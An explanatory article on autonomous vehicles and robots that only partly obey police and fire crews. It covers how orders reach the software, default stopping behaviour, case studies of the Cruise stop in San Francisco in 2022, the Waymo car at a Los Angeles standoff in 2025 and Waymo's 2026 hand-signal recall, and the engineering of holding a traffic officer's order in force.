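# Partial compliance and override in human command of autonomous vehicles and robots

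## Who can command a driverless vehicle or robot, and what counts as obeying

A police motorcycle officer in San Francisco was holding back traffic at an intersection to keep a lane open for a motorcade. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped at the intersection, then drove around the officer and into the motorcade lane. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) published this account from Deputy Chief Nicole Jones of the San Francisco Police Department in *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025).

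Partial compliance occurs when a machine does only some of what a person ordered, as when a car stops for an officer but doesn't stay stopped as the officer needs. It has become a practical problem wherever driverless vehicles share streets with police and fire crews. The order can be a word, a gesture, a siren, a strip of tape or a phone call, and the machine can be a taxi, a truck or a sidewalk delivery robot.

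Most of the road evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from Waymo alone, because California revoked the permit of its main rival, Cruise, in 2023 and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business the following year. Much of the evidence is also anecdotal. Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025), in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, a Texas A&M Transportation Institute study for the state's transportation department, point out that manufacturers control much of the driving data and may keep it private as proprietary. The evidence therefore relies heavily on officers' recollections and city complaint logs. The officers are not especially hostile to driverless cars, though. The officials PERF interviewed in four cities had not found that the cars endanger the public more than human drivers do.

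### How an order gets into the machine

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. It repeats the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street. Perception software uses their readings to identify objects and gives each one a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist" or "cone". Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. A planner then picks a path towards the destination that avoids the objects and follows the traffic rules, and a controller turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs use one trained network for several of these steps.

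In this loop, a traffic officer is initially an object in the road. To treat the officer as someone giving orders, the software has to recognise the raised palm as an instruction, and the planner has to keep that instruction in force until the officer lifts it. One plausible explanation of the motorcade case is that the car treated the motorcycle standing in the lane as an obstacle, which it would normally wait for briefly and then go round. We can't tell from Jones's account whether this happened.

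A driverless vehicle detects sirens, flares, gestures and tape through its own sensors, but an order can also reach it through a person somewhere else. A remote assistant looks at the vehicle's camera feed and advises it or gives it a new goal, while the software on board still works out the steering and braking. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, so the quality of the data link is critical. An officer on the phone may not know which of the two has answered. If the officer says "Back it up now," a remote driver can reverse the vehicle directly, but a remote assistant has to translate the order into a goal, and the software then has to find a path that it accepts.

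Police can also try to reach every vehicle at once with a geofence, a boundary on the vehicle's digital map that marks an area as closed. Officials described improvised arrangements to PERF. Austin's dispatch computer emails the companies whenever there is a critical fire. Police calls change too fast for that, so Lieutenant William White of the Austin police gave the companies a list of keywords, such as "active shooter", to watch for on a social media feed. San Francisco's dispatchers send out an automatic geofence for certain incidents, and the department asks them to call the companies whenever they reroute buses. Trefz and colleagues describe a version in which the city sends an email and the company then sets the boundary, which makes the email closer to a request than an order. California has since given emergency officials a formal power to issue such messages.

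Last, someone can get into the driver's seat. According to PERF, an officer can disable a Waymo's self-driving without the company's help, by opening any door or making sure the car is in park. To drive the car away, the officer needs the company to put it in manual mode, and can request this by calling the company's hotline or pressing a button on the steering wheel that starts a call to a support specialist. If the doors are locked, the officer has to call the hotline or break a window to get in.

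### Why "stop" is the default

When an automated driving system cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. This is reasonable up to a point, because a stationary car will not run into anyone. Stopping also requires very little understanding of the scene, so the system can brake even when it cannot interpret what an officer wants.

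The risk in question is mostly the vehicle's own, so a car stopped across the exit of a fire station has reached a stable state even though it is blocking a fire engine. California regulators now use the term "vehicle immobilization" for cases where a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transportation authority said such unplanned stops lasted from minutes to hours.

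Pulling over after a collision can be more dangerous than stopping in place. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the person underneath, dragging them about 20 feet. Trefz and colleagues trace the pull-over manoeuvre to earlier complaints about Cruise cars stopping in traffic. The software had registered a minor collision and could not detect that anyone was under the car.

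Companies have not settled on one response. Some vehicles pull over and wait for help, others stop in the roadway and call for it, and a few developers let the vehicle try to resolve the situation itself. Responders told Trefz and colleagues that this last policy had led vehicles to try to cross active emergency scenes and to keep edging forward after officers told them to stop. An officer facing an unfamiliar driverless car cannot reliably predict what it will do.

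### Who gives the orders

State traffic codes in the United States generally make it an offence for a human driver to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a police officer directing traffic. The officer's orders override traffic signals, so a driver should go through a red light if an officer waves them through. Many states extend similar authority to firefighters at an emergency. On paper, the duty to obey also applies to automated vehicles. Texas requires them to follow the whole traffic code, and California has made companies certify, before they can charge passengers, that their vehicles can comply with all the rules of the road. However, the word "wilfully" is a poor fit for planning software, and who is responsible for a breach is a separate question.

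Passengers can choose the destination and talk to the company's support staff, but they have no power to direct traffic. The company has the most practical control because it writes the software, staffs the phones and sets the geofences. If a person owns a robot outright, some of that control passes to them.

Bystanders have no authority over driverless cars, but they can stop them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Police officers do have authority, but shouting at a Waymo may not work, since Jones told PERF that the cars had no voice link to the outside. Some delivery robots carry a one-way microphone, so a remote operator can hear an instruction and move the robot. Whether an order works depends on whether the machine has a way to receive it, and the people who can control a machine are not always those with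 legal authority over it.

### Forms and causes of partial compliance

Partial compliance takes several forms.

- The machine obeys but gives up too soon, as in the motorcade case.
- It obeys late. A car that pulls aside only after the fire engine has had to brake has given way, but not when it counted.
- It obeys somewhere else. Truck inspectors often direct drivers to a clearing off the highway or onto a weigh scale, and an automated truck that relies on mapped routes may be unable to follow them there.
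- It substitutes a default. Austin police found that driverless cars meeting a street closure would, in White's words, "freeze until they figure out what's going on".
- It stalls between two orders, for instance when an officer tells it to move and the company's remote staff tell it to wait.

Whether a vehicle has obeyed an order depends on the order's purpose, so departing from the literal order is not always a failure. Waymo designs its cars to pull over to a safe location when they detect a police car's emergency lights, and a sensible human driver does the same. An officer making a traffic stop can accept the car driving another fifty yards, but an officer standing beside a downed power line needs it to stop immediately.

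Each of these forms can have any of four causes. The machine may not have perceived the order, or it may have misread it. It may have read the order correctly, but another rule outweighed it in the planner. For example, officers at a crash often send traffic the wrong way down a lane, which the software must normally avoid. Finally, the machine may have understood the order and deliberately refused, a capability that engineers have so far built mainly into experimental robots.

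A machine can misread hand signals because the officers giving them don't follow a shared convention, which makes it hard for developers to train the software. Texas has official hand signals for directing traffic in its administrative code, but Trefz and colleagues came across them only after holding a two-day meeting on the subject with police, fire crews and industry. They think most agencies overlook these signals, which don't cover some situations.

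The clearest refusal in the Texas study came from a Cruise employee reached remotely. Austin police reported that the employee would not let an officer move a disabled car because the employee did not believe the caller was a police officer. This delayed the police, but the concern was reasonable, because a thief could take over a car if claiming to be an officer were enough.

Each cause needs a different fix. Better sensors do not help when the planning software detected an order but gave something else priority, and retraining the gesture software would not have helped the officer on the phone to Cruise. But the causes look alike from the street, and the company holds the evidence that would distinguish them. White told PERF about incidents in which Waymo reviewed its own video and reported that the car had operated within its parameters. He then found an officer's body-camera footage and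 concluded that, if those were the parameters, the car was breaking the law.

### What police and researchers asked for

Little of this was a surprise. In July 2019 the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and PERF brought together police, industry and traffic safety specialists for a two-day workshop sponsored by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. *Autonomous Road Vehicles and Law Enforcement* (Goodison, Barnum and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The participants worked through scenarios involving traffic stops, collisions, emergencies and other encounters, such as exclusion zones. They identified 33 needs, and the project team ranked 17 of them as top priorities based on their importance and the chance of solving them.

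Several of the 17 challenges listed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Report identifies 17 major challenges facing law enforcement interactions with automated vehicles* (2020) involve partial compliance, though there were few cases to observe at the time. One is the complexity of spoken and gestured orders, which may tell a vehicle to move over a lane, go forward 100 yards, turn into a particular parking lot, or leave because the stop is over. Another is the lack of a consistent set of manoeuvres for a traffic stop. A third is that impostors could command a vehicle that obeys lights or sound alone. The panel wanted a secure electronic channel between police and vehicles, but conceded that it could be a target for hackers.

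According to the National Institute of Justice's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the panel expected only limited fleets in a few American cities within five years, which was about right. It also expected few of them to run without a human on board who could take over, but by August 2023 Cruise had approval for round-the-clock commercial service in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Many of the proposed solutions assumed the police would have more time than they did.

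Researchers commonly sort encounters between responders and driverless vehicles into three types. In a direct interaction, a responder physically handles the vehicle, for example to reach a victim inside. In an indirect interaction, the responder communicates from a distance through hand signals, sirens or flashing lights. An informational interaction is an exchange of documents such as the registration. The COPS Office, the Justice Department's community policing office, uses these types in its white paper *Public Safety Considerations for Automated Driving System (ADS) Deployment*. The research behind the paper included a survey of 378 members of police and other responder agencies, according to the office's summary (COPS Office, 2025). The distinction is older than the paper, though. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published guidance on first responders in 2020,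 and in the revised edition AVSC (2024) credits earlier work by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners, a research partnership of carmakers.

Most road cases of partial compliance are indirect interactions, in which someone signals to the vehicle without touching it and the software has to interpret the order. The scheme doesn't cover phone calls asking a remote assistant to move a car, which involve no physical contact, signal to the vehicle or exchange of papers. These calls are one of the main ways officers now try to get a stuck vehicle out of the road.

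Responders made more concrete requests at the Texas team's meeting in spring 2024, which 57 people from 36 organisations attended. They wanted the vehicle to show that it had understood them, perhaps with a particular flashing light or a message over a speaker. They also wanted one emergency number for all companies and a required ratio of remote operators to vehicles, because many had complained of long waits on the line. One responder asked for a "golden key" that would work on any company's cars, and the industry participants agreed. The industry participants were warier of conspicuous exterior markings, which they feared would make other drivers behave oddly around the cars. Trefz and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 82 percent of emergency officials had received no training on automated vehicles.

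PERF went back to the police in 2025 to see what had changed since the workshop. There were now geofences, hotlines and liaison officers, which the officials mostly spoke well of, but still not the common set of behaviours that the 2019 panel had asked for. Los Angeles had only one company to deal with, and the city's police commander wanted a single standard and a single call centre before more arrived. Jones had the same worry, saying that with 50 companies on the road, "my cops are not going to retain 50 different training videos".

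## Two police stops: San Francisco 2022 and Los Angeles 2025

Bystanders filmed police dealing with a driverless car in San Francisco in April 2022 and another in Los Angeles in late 2025. The San Francisco car moved when police wanted it to stay still. In Los Angeles, police wanted the car to leave, but it slowed down. Nobody was injured in either encounter. The public evidence for each consists of only a phone video and a few sentences each from the police and the company.

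### San Francisco, 1 April 2022

At about 10 pm on a Friday, officers saw a car driving without headlights at Clement Street and 8th Avenue, a police spokesman told Carscoops (2022). The car was an empty Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, which had begun giving the public free night-time rides earlier that year. One of Cruise's remote staff had switched the lights off by mistake, according to a timeline by Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, in Brad Ideas' *We find out what happens when SF Police pull over an unmanned Cruise robocar*. The timeline covers events before and after those shown in a bystander's video, and press reports describe the video itself.

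1. Police come up behind the car with their lights flashing. The car detects them, stops in its lane and asks for a remote assistant.
2. The video starts, with the car at a red light and the police car behind it. The light turns green and the car stays where it is, as Crowe (2022), in *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police*, noticed.
3. An officer walks up, looks through the driver's window and tries the door, which is locked. Someone says, "Ain't nobody in it."
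4. The officer walks back towards the patrol car.
5. The Cruise car pulls away, crosses the intersection on green and pulls over on the far side with its hazard lights blinking. Crowe put this at less than ten seconds.
6. The patrol car follows. Officers get out and peer through the windows while passers-by laugh.
7. The officers see a phone number on a screen inside the car and call it. Cruise's staff lower the window and talk to them.

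Accounts differ on how the stop ended. According to Templeton, the remote staff turned the headlights back on and the car returned to service, while the police said a maintenance team came and took control of it. Police issued no citation.

The car went through a green light and stopped on the next block, so it was probably not fleeing, although Marioni (2022), in *Self-driving robotaxi caught on video speeding away from San Francisco police*, wrote that it seemed to be making a run for it. A police spokesman described the event more mildly than the headlines did, telling Carscoops that the car "moved forward but stopped again to yield for the officers".

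The clip had been online since 2 April, according to Engadget's *An autonomous Cruise vehicle left police confused* (2022), but it spread widely only a week later. Cruise responded the next day that the car had yielded and then pulled over at the nearest safe location, "as intended". The company then emailed Crowe that its own personnel had directed the car to cross the intersection, which the earlier statement had not mentioned. It said they did so once it was apparent that the police were stopping this particular car, and once the officer was clear of it.

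So a person was involved in the decision, but it's less clear how much of it they made. In Templeton's timeline, the remote staff confirmed that this was a traffic stop, and the car then picked the spot and drove there. Cruise also told him that the car would make the same move without help if it detected a traffic stop. Either way, the car was following company procedure, so the procedure is what needs examining.

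### How two sensible rules looked like flight

Under the procedure, a vehicle yields when police come up behind it with their lights on, and if they want it to stop, it does so somewhere safe, out of traffic. Most driving instructors would endorse both rules. A human driver usually follows both at once by signalling, slowing down and pulling over to the kerb.

The Cruise car did them separately, with enough time in between for an officer to walk up, try the door and turn round. The gap makes sense from the company's side, because police with flashing lights may only want to get past, and a remote assistant had to confirm that these officers didn't. By then the car was standing in a traffic lane at an intersection, and the second rule still applied.

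Cruise also waited until the officer was clear of the car, which was clearly safer than driving off with the officer's hand on the door. But the officer got clear by walking away after checking the car, so driving off at that moment, though safest, looked most like an escape.

Templeton thought the procedure was wrong. He wrote that human drivers who are unsure where to stop sometimes edge forward, but rarely once police are on foot. He thought a car should generally not drive off when officers are walking towards it, unless they tell it to. On Clement Street, a patrol car with flashing lights was behind the Cruise car, and the officers, who could see the whole street, hadn't asked it to move. These facts weaken two defences Cruise could offer, that the officer was walking the other way and that standing in a live lane is dangerous for officers too.

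The hazard lights might have told the officer that the car was relocating if they had come on before it moved, but Templeton lists them after the second stop. He suggested an external speaker, with remote staff connecting as soon as the car detects the police, so that officers wouldn't need to phone anyone. A single sentence saying that the car was about to cross the intersection would probably have been enough. Cruise had a dedicated phone line and had posted a 20-minute training video for responders the previous November, but these officers found the number only at the second stop.

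An officer on foot also needs to know that the car will stay put. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) raised this with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) more than three years later. It pointed out that an officer can ask a human driver to turn off the engine and step out. With an empty car, the officer may have to get a remote assistant's attention, ask for a window to be opened and obtain an assurance, while allowing for the possibility that the car hasn't recognised the stop.

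An earlier draft of California's new rules would have required an indicator, readable from outside, showing when a car would remain stopped. The DMV removed that requirement from a revised draft in late 2025, and the agency complained that the DMV had accepted the industry's arguments. The agency cited a crash near a freeway on-ramp, where firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up close to an overturned vehicle with injured people inside. The crew couldn't tell whether the cars would move, so they put up barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

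On Clement Street, such an indicator would have been unlit, warning the officer that the car had stopped but might still drive away. Cruise would also have had to define when a stopped car could be relied on to stay stopped.

### Los Angeles, 30 November 2025

Reports of the Los Angeles stop disagree on the day. Radio Big Boy's *Driverless Cab Drives Past Police Standoff While Suspect Is On The Ground* (2025) gives Sunday 30 November, the date used here. El-Bawab, Stone and Looft (2025), in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*, put it early on Friday 28 November, and other outlets said Monday or Tuesday. Tuesday is impossible, because the video was on X by Monday 1 December. The reports agree more closely on the time, about 3:40 am, and ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025) gives the location as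 First Street and Broadway.

Officers had chased a stolen vehicle and were making a felony stop, a high-risk arrest with guns drawn. A white pickup stood at the intersection with its door open. Its driver lay face down on the road while officers aimed at him and shouted instructions. Police cars with flashing lights filled the street beyond.

A Waymo with at least one passenger then turned left into the intersection and passed within feet of the man on the ground. It slowed almost to a stop near him, and its right turn signal came on. Officers shouted at the car, which then drove on and left. Waymo said it was in the immediate vicinity for no more than 15 seconds. Vince (2025), in *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene*, reports that the suspect lifts his head to look at the car in the footage.

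One of the two disputed points in this sequence is the color of the traffic light. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress* has the car turning "at the tail end of a yellow light", whereas Wilkins, in *Cops Stunned as Waymo Cruises Through Active Police Standoff*, has it running a red. Both were describing bystander video, and the press quoted neither Waymo nor the police about the light. A car that enters on a late yellow can still be turning when the light goes red, so both accounts may describe the same moment. Without the car's own log, neither is strong evidence.

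The accounts differ in how they report what the officers shouted. Only Wilkins quotes the video directly, with "Go to your left!" said twice as the car signalled right. Jalopnik, also working from the video, wrote that police yelled at the car to keep moving. Radio Big Boy wrote that they yelled at it to move away. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff*, which drew on NBC News, said that they directed it out of the scene. The paraphrases all suggest that the officers wanted the car to leave, and not by way of the right-hand kerb.

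The accounts also appear to conflict over whether the street was closed. The Daily Dot's *"Incredible": Waymo robotaxi casually drives into active LAPD standoff in viral video* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its car came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an unblocked area, where human drivers were also travelling. The police told El-Bawab and colleagues that officers had not yet blocked off traffic, and did so afterwards. Both accounts could be true if patrol cars were blocking the road ahead but nobody had closed the intersection. In that case, the Waymo failed to infer what most people would from a row of flashing lights and drawn guns, but it did not drive through a closure or ignore an order to stay out.

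Waymo did not explain in its statement why the car slowed. Jalopnik suggested that the car may have been trying to pull over, which is the most plausible explanation, since Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they detect police lights. If so, the Los Angeles car slowed almost to a stop beside a man at gunpoint because it was following much the same rule that had made the stationary San Francisco car start moving.

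InsideEVs' *'The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car'* offered a different guess about the turn itself. It suggested that, with no blocked lane, flashing perimeter or officer signalling it to stop, the software may have judged the planned left turn safest and classed the suspect as an obstacle outside its path. That account of the software's decision is believable, but the description of the scene is hard to reconcile with the video, which shows plenty of flashing lights.

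The car probably left because it was continuing its trip, not because of the shouting. As Wilkins noted, Waymo's cars do not respond to spoken commands from outside. From the pavement, however, its departure would look the same as late compliance, which could lead an officer to expect shouting to work on another car.

The passenger had a "Pull Over" control, but according to InsideEVs, the software determines where the car stops and won't brake hard in an active lane. Pulling over was the wrong thing to do there anyway. The police had a 24-hour hotline to Waymo, but the encounter took less time than a phone call. As SFMTA describes it, California's new standard for connecting emergency workers to a remote assistant is 30 seconds, so a company could meet it and still answer after the car had gone.

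The remaining options are the software on board or a physical obstacle. Jalopnik pointed out that a police car parked across the junction would have kept the Waymo out, because these cars are good at avoiding solid objects. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a later case on a Bay Area freeway, where highway patrol officers used this method by steering their cruisers into the path of a Waymo that was trying to pass them. It works, but it takes officers and cars that may not be available in the first minute of a felony stop.

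### Is stopping always safe?

The Clement Street stop, like Cruise's much more serious 2023 dragging accident, supports the conclusion that an autonomous car should stay put when in doubt. The car had no passengers to protect, and police had no suspect to arrest. The officers on foot were most at risk, mainly because the car might start moving. Once it had stopped for them, it should have stayed stopped until they cleared it to move.

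In Los Angeles, stopping behind the line before the turn would have kept the car's passengers out of the way and given the officers one less thing to watch, but stopping after the turn, where the car nearly did, would have been close to the worst action available.

- The passengers would have been sitting in the line of fire, and they might have opened a door and got out.
- The officers would have had bystanders to protect, and possibly a car blocking their view of an unsearched pickup.
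- The suspect was lying still under the guns of several people whose attention the car was dividing. A less compliant man might have used it as cover.

None of this happened. The police said the car did not affect their tactics, and Jalopnik concluded that the passengers "were not in any actual danger". Alex Choi, who posted the video, wrote that the car had driven them "right into crossfire", but nobody fired. Jalopnik's conclusion relies on the suspect having stayed calm, which the car could not have predicted, so the risk was real, though probably small.

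A clearer counterexample came at about 4 am on 5 April 2022, four days after the Clement Street stop, when a San Francisco fire engine was heading to a three-alarm fire with its lights and sirens on. A garbage truck was working in the street, so the engine moved into the opposing lane to pass it. A driverless Cruise car coming the other way stopped beside the truck and blocked the only gap. The car did not reverse, and the engine could not get through until the truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. In SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC's Application* (2022), the city said the incident had slowed the response to a fire that injured people and damaged property. It concluded that stopping is "not always the appropriate way" to reach a minimal risk condition.

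Stopping by default can also harm passengers. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo says he missed his flight* (2025) mentions riders harassed by pedestrians who stood in the car's path. A car that always stops for a person in front of it avoids hitting that person, but it also lets a hostile stranger trap the passengers.

So "always stop" fails as a general rule. A more defensible rule is that a car should stop before it enters a police or fire scene, and stay where it is if an officer has stopped it. If it is already inside the scene or blocking a crew, it should get out slowly, reversing if necessary. Most competent human drivers do roughly this without being taught.

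The car must then recognise the scene, and the great advantage of stopping was that it didn't have to. These cases give only modest support for the obvious remedy, which is to have a person look through the cameras and decide. On Clement Street a person looked, correctly identified a traffic stop, and approved a move that still confused the police. At First and Broadway there was hardly time for anyone to look.

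Someone who favours the default could also argue that its mistakes are easier to undo. A car that wrongly stays put usually causes a delay, while one that wrongly moves can run somebody over. This is a good argument on a quiet street but a much weaker one when the delay is to a fire engine. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how often a stopped car obstructs something urgent and how often a moving one misreads the people around it. Two videos and a blocked fire engine can show that the default isn't always right, but they aren't enough to estimate those rates.

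### What the companies changed

Cruise said it had fixed the problem that left the headlights off, but didn't say how. Templeton guessed that it had trained its remote staff better or added a warning to their screens. The company announced no change to the manoeuvre that had confused the police, which is consistent with its description of the manoeuvre as intended. Cruise met the city's police and transport officials and let them review the car's own video, which is more access than most outsiders get. The city called this "extremely valuable".

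A month before the stop, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told an investor conference that when police pulled over a driverless car, it had to go smoothly, according to BusinessLIVE's *US police pull over driverless Cruise car, leaving everyone confused* (2022). San Francisco evidently thought this stop had not gone smoothly, and in May it cited the stop and the blocked fire engine when it asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, to amend its draft approval of Cruise's paid driverless rides. Cruise had already argued that its cars' responses to traffic officers and emergency vehicles were a matter for the DMV, not the commission. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved the permit on 2 June for up to 30 cars between 10 pm and 6 am.

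Waymo said it learns from unusual events like the one in Los Angeles. It did not name any specific change to how its cars treat police lights, drawn guns or the kerb beside an arrest. The Los Angeles police said the division that writes their driverless-car protocols was in regular contact with Waymo, but it was unclear whether that division would investigate.

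## Police hand signals and roadblocks: from a 2023 fire scene to the 2026 recall

On 9 February 2023, a driverless Waymo arrived at a fire near San Francisco's Sunset District while firefighters were filling their hoses, and it kept edging towards one of them. A police officer lit a road flare and shouted at the car, "No, you stay!" The local news site Mission Local uncovered footage of the incident, which Cole (2023) described in *‘You Stay!’*.

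The officer radioed that the car was "inching slowly and closely to one of the water lines" and asked for someone to come out and disable it. Waymo's remote staff disabled it in the intersection of 21st Avenue and Noriega Street. While it was stopped there, the officer remarked that it made a decent barricade. Near the end of the video, someone appears to get in and drive it away.

Creeping forward a metre or two can help a self-driving car see whether the way is clear when something blocks its view at a junction, and human drivers often do the same. The car on Noriega Street may have been doing this. It may also have failed to recognise a hose lying on the road as something to avoid, or treated the flare as an obstacle to get round. In any case, an officer can't turn away from a creeping car until somebody switches it off. According to Cole, Waymo responded that it was working on teaching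 its cars to follow instructions from emergency personnel and other drivers.

An encounter between a Waymo robotaxi and a police officer at a parade in Phoenix went better. *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop*, an undated article on a British motoring site, is sometimes placed in January 2025, but its mention that Britain approved Ford's BlueCruise driving aid "in April" points to 2023. The rider, Johnny Romano, said his Waymo reached the closed road, turned round, tried to go round the block and came out near the front of the same parade. A motorcycle officer got off his bike and signalled for the car to turn around, while the passengers protested that they weren't driving it. Waymo said the car pulled to the side, made a multi-point turn and left the blocked lane within 90 seconds of the interaction with the officer.

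That is slow by human standards, but the car did what the officer asked and nobody had to block it. Waymo's figure of 90 seconds excludes the failed detour. When police close a street for a parade, most drivers assume that the next few streets are closed too. The route software seems to have ruled out only the street where the car met the closure. Romano thought the car turned round in response to the second officer. But Waymo's support staff had phoned him and stayed on the line until he arrived, so a person may have helped choose the turn. It is unclear from either account whether one did.

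### The crash behind the recall

By 2026, Waymo's cars could evidently recognise at least some gestures. On 8 May that year, one approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped fully at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

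Waymo described this sequence in a defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The report became recall 26E087. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid retells the sequence in the most detail, in *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, which appears to be the whole fleet.

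A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo updated the cars' software over the air, so none had to go back to a garage. The update began in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November and announced it the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The public learned of the defect two weeks after Waymo had finished updating the cars. TecnoAndroid partly attributes the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle manual traffic control.

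Waymo filed a separate recall the same day for cars that drive into closed freeway lanes, after California had banned its driverless cars from freeways. That filing lists eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. For the hand-signal recall, press accounts describe only the crash on 8 May and don't mention whether anyone was hurt. One crash is not enough to estimate how often the cars lost track of an order. There may well have been other cases that nobody recorded, because a car that sets off early into an empty intersection causes no damage and often prompts no complaint.

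The fault in the software is also uncertain. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture once the officer was out of view. This is the simplest explanation, but the facts fit others. The software may have stored the order for only a few seconds, or it may still have had the order when the vehicle moved but given more weight to an intersection that looked clear. Storing the order for longer would fix the first of these two faults but not the second.

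Either way, the car stopped following the officer's order when it was most useful. Police direct traffic by hand largely because drivers can't safely manage the intersection themselves, and here an obstruction was hiding the other vehicle. The officer probably had a better view than the car, so the intersection looking empty to the car was weak evidence that the order no longer applied.

### From a gesture to an order in force

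The engineering differs between companies, but any system that obeys a traffic officer has to do roughly six things.

1. Detect the person. The sensors have to pick out a human figure, often at night and among flashing lights, and the software has to follow that same figure from one video frame to the next.
2. Judge the person's authority. The clues are a uniform or reflective vest, a position in the roadway and a patrol car nearby. Construction flaggers and crossing guards have some of these too, and a pedestrian hailing a friend can make the same movement as an officer.
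3. Read the movement. A common method marks the shoulders, elbows and wrists as points in each frame and feeds a second or two of their motion to a trained network, which assigns a probability to each possible meaning. A single frame is often ambiguous, because a raised palm can be an order to stop or the top of a wave.
4. Decide whom the gesture addresses. An officer at a crossroads may face four streams of traffic, and an arm movement that orders one of them to go means nothing to the other three. The software has to compare the direction of the officer's body, head and arm with the lanes on its map.
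5. Keep the order in force. The software has to store the order, attach it to the right lane and hold it until something lifts it.
6. Rank the order. It has to outweigh the green light, the planned route and the general aim of not holding up traffic.

Errors accumulate over the six steps. If a system gets each step right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it handles about 89 percent of orders correctly (0.98⁶). These figures are illustrative, but they show why a high score for recognising gestures in video clips is weak evidence that a car will obey an officer. A clip of one officer in full view, facing the camera, tests little more than whether the software can read the movement. It also ends before the software has to keep following the order, which is where the car on 8 May seems to have failed.

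In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves the car through a red light. Obeying a false order to go could cause a collision, while obeying a false order to stop usually causes a short delay. It therefore makes sense for the car to accept a stop signal from almost anyone standing in the road, but to require much better evidence of authority before driving through a red light.

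An autonomous vehicle that detects an order but gives it too little priority behaves much like one that missed the order. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a video of a Waymo at a Bay Area intersection where police appear to be directing traffic in place of the lights. The car has a green turn light and moves slowly towards oncoming traffic until an officer walks up to it. The software may have missed the officers, or it may have detected them and followed the light anyway.

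Waymo has acknowledged ranking errors in another setting, freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed some of the cars' behaviour there to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards. A car can therefore enter an area it should stay out of while avoiding another hazard.

### An order that lapses

An officer might direct traffic from the middle of a junction where the traffic lights still work. The light facing the car stays green while the officer stops the car, lets the cross street go, and then waves the car on.

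| Time | What happens | A car that follows only the gesture it can see | A car that holds the order until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The officer faces the car and raises a palm | Stops | Stops |
| 6 seconds | The officer lowers the arm | Finds no stop signal and starts to creep | Stays |
| 8 seconds | The officer turns to the cross street and waves it on | May take the wave as its own order to go | Stays, because the wave is for others |
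| 12 seconds | A van hides the officer | Finds a green light and no officer, and drives in | Stays |
| 20 seconds | The officer turns back and beckons | Is already in the junction | Goes |

The car that follows only what it can see can go wrong at three points. At six seconds, it treats a lowered arm as permission. At eight seconds, it reads the movement correctly but applies it to the wrong traffic. At twelve seconds, it treats the officer's disappearance as the end of the order, which is similar to what Waymo described in its account of the 8 May crash.

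Human drivers rarely make these mistakes because they assume a stop order lasts until the officer waves them on. An officer can't hold up one palm for a whole minute while directing other traffic, so lowering it doesn't mean the waiting drivers can go.

Engineers could make the order fade gradually instead of vanishing. Suppose officers hold a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average, and that the release is equally likely to come at any moment. The probability that the order still stands *t* seconds after the car last saw the officer is then

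p(t) = e^(−t/40).

After a van has blocked the view for three seconds, the probability is still 93 percent, so setting off would be reckless. After a minute, it falls to 22 percent.

That probability is too high for the car to go, because wrongly driving into the junction is much worse than wrongly waiting a little longer. If it is 200 times as bad, the car should move only when p is below 1/201, or about half a percent, which takes about three and a half minutes of not seeing the officer. Both the 40 seconds and the factor of 200 are invented for this example, but no plausible values would make it sensible to leave after a few seconds.

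A car that waits three and a half minutes at a working junction is also a nuisance, so a timer isn't enough. The car needs positive evidence that it is free to go. The best evidence is the officer turning to face it and beckoning. It is also decent evidence if the cars alongside set off, provided they were under the same order, or if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves while the lights run normally.

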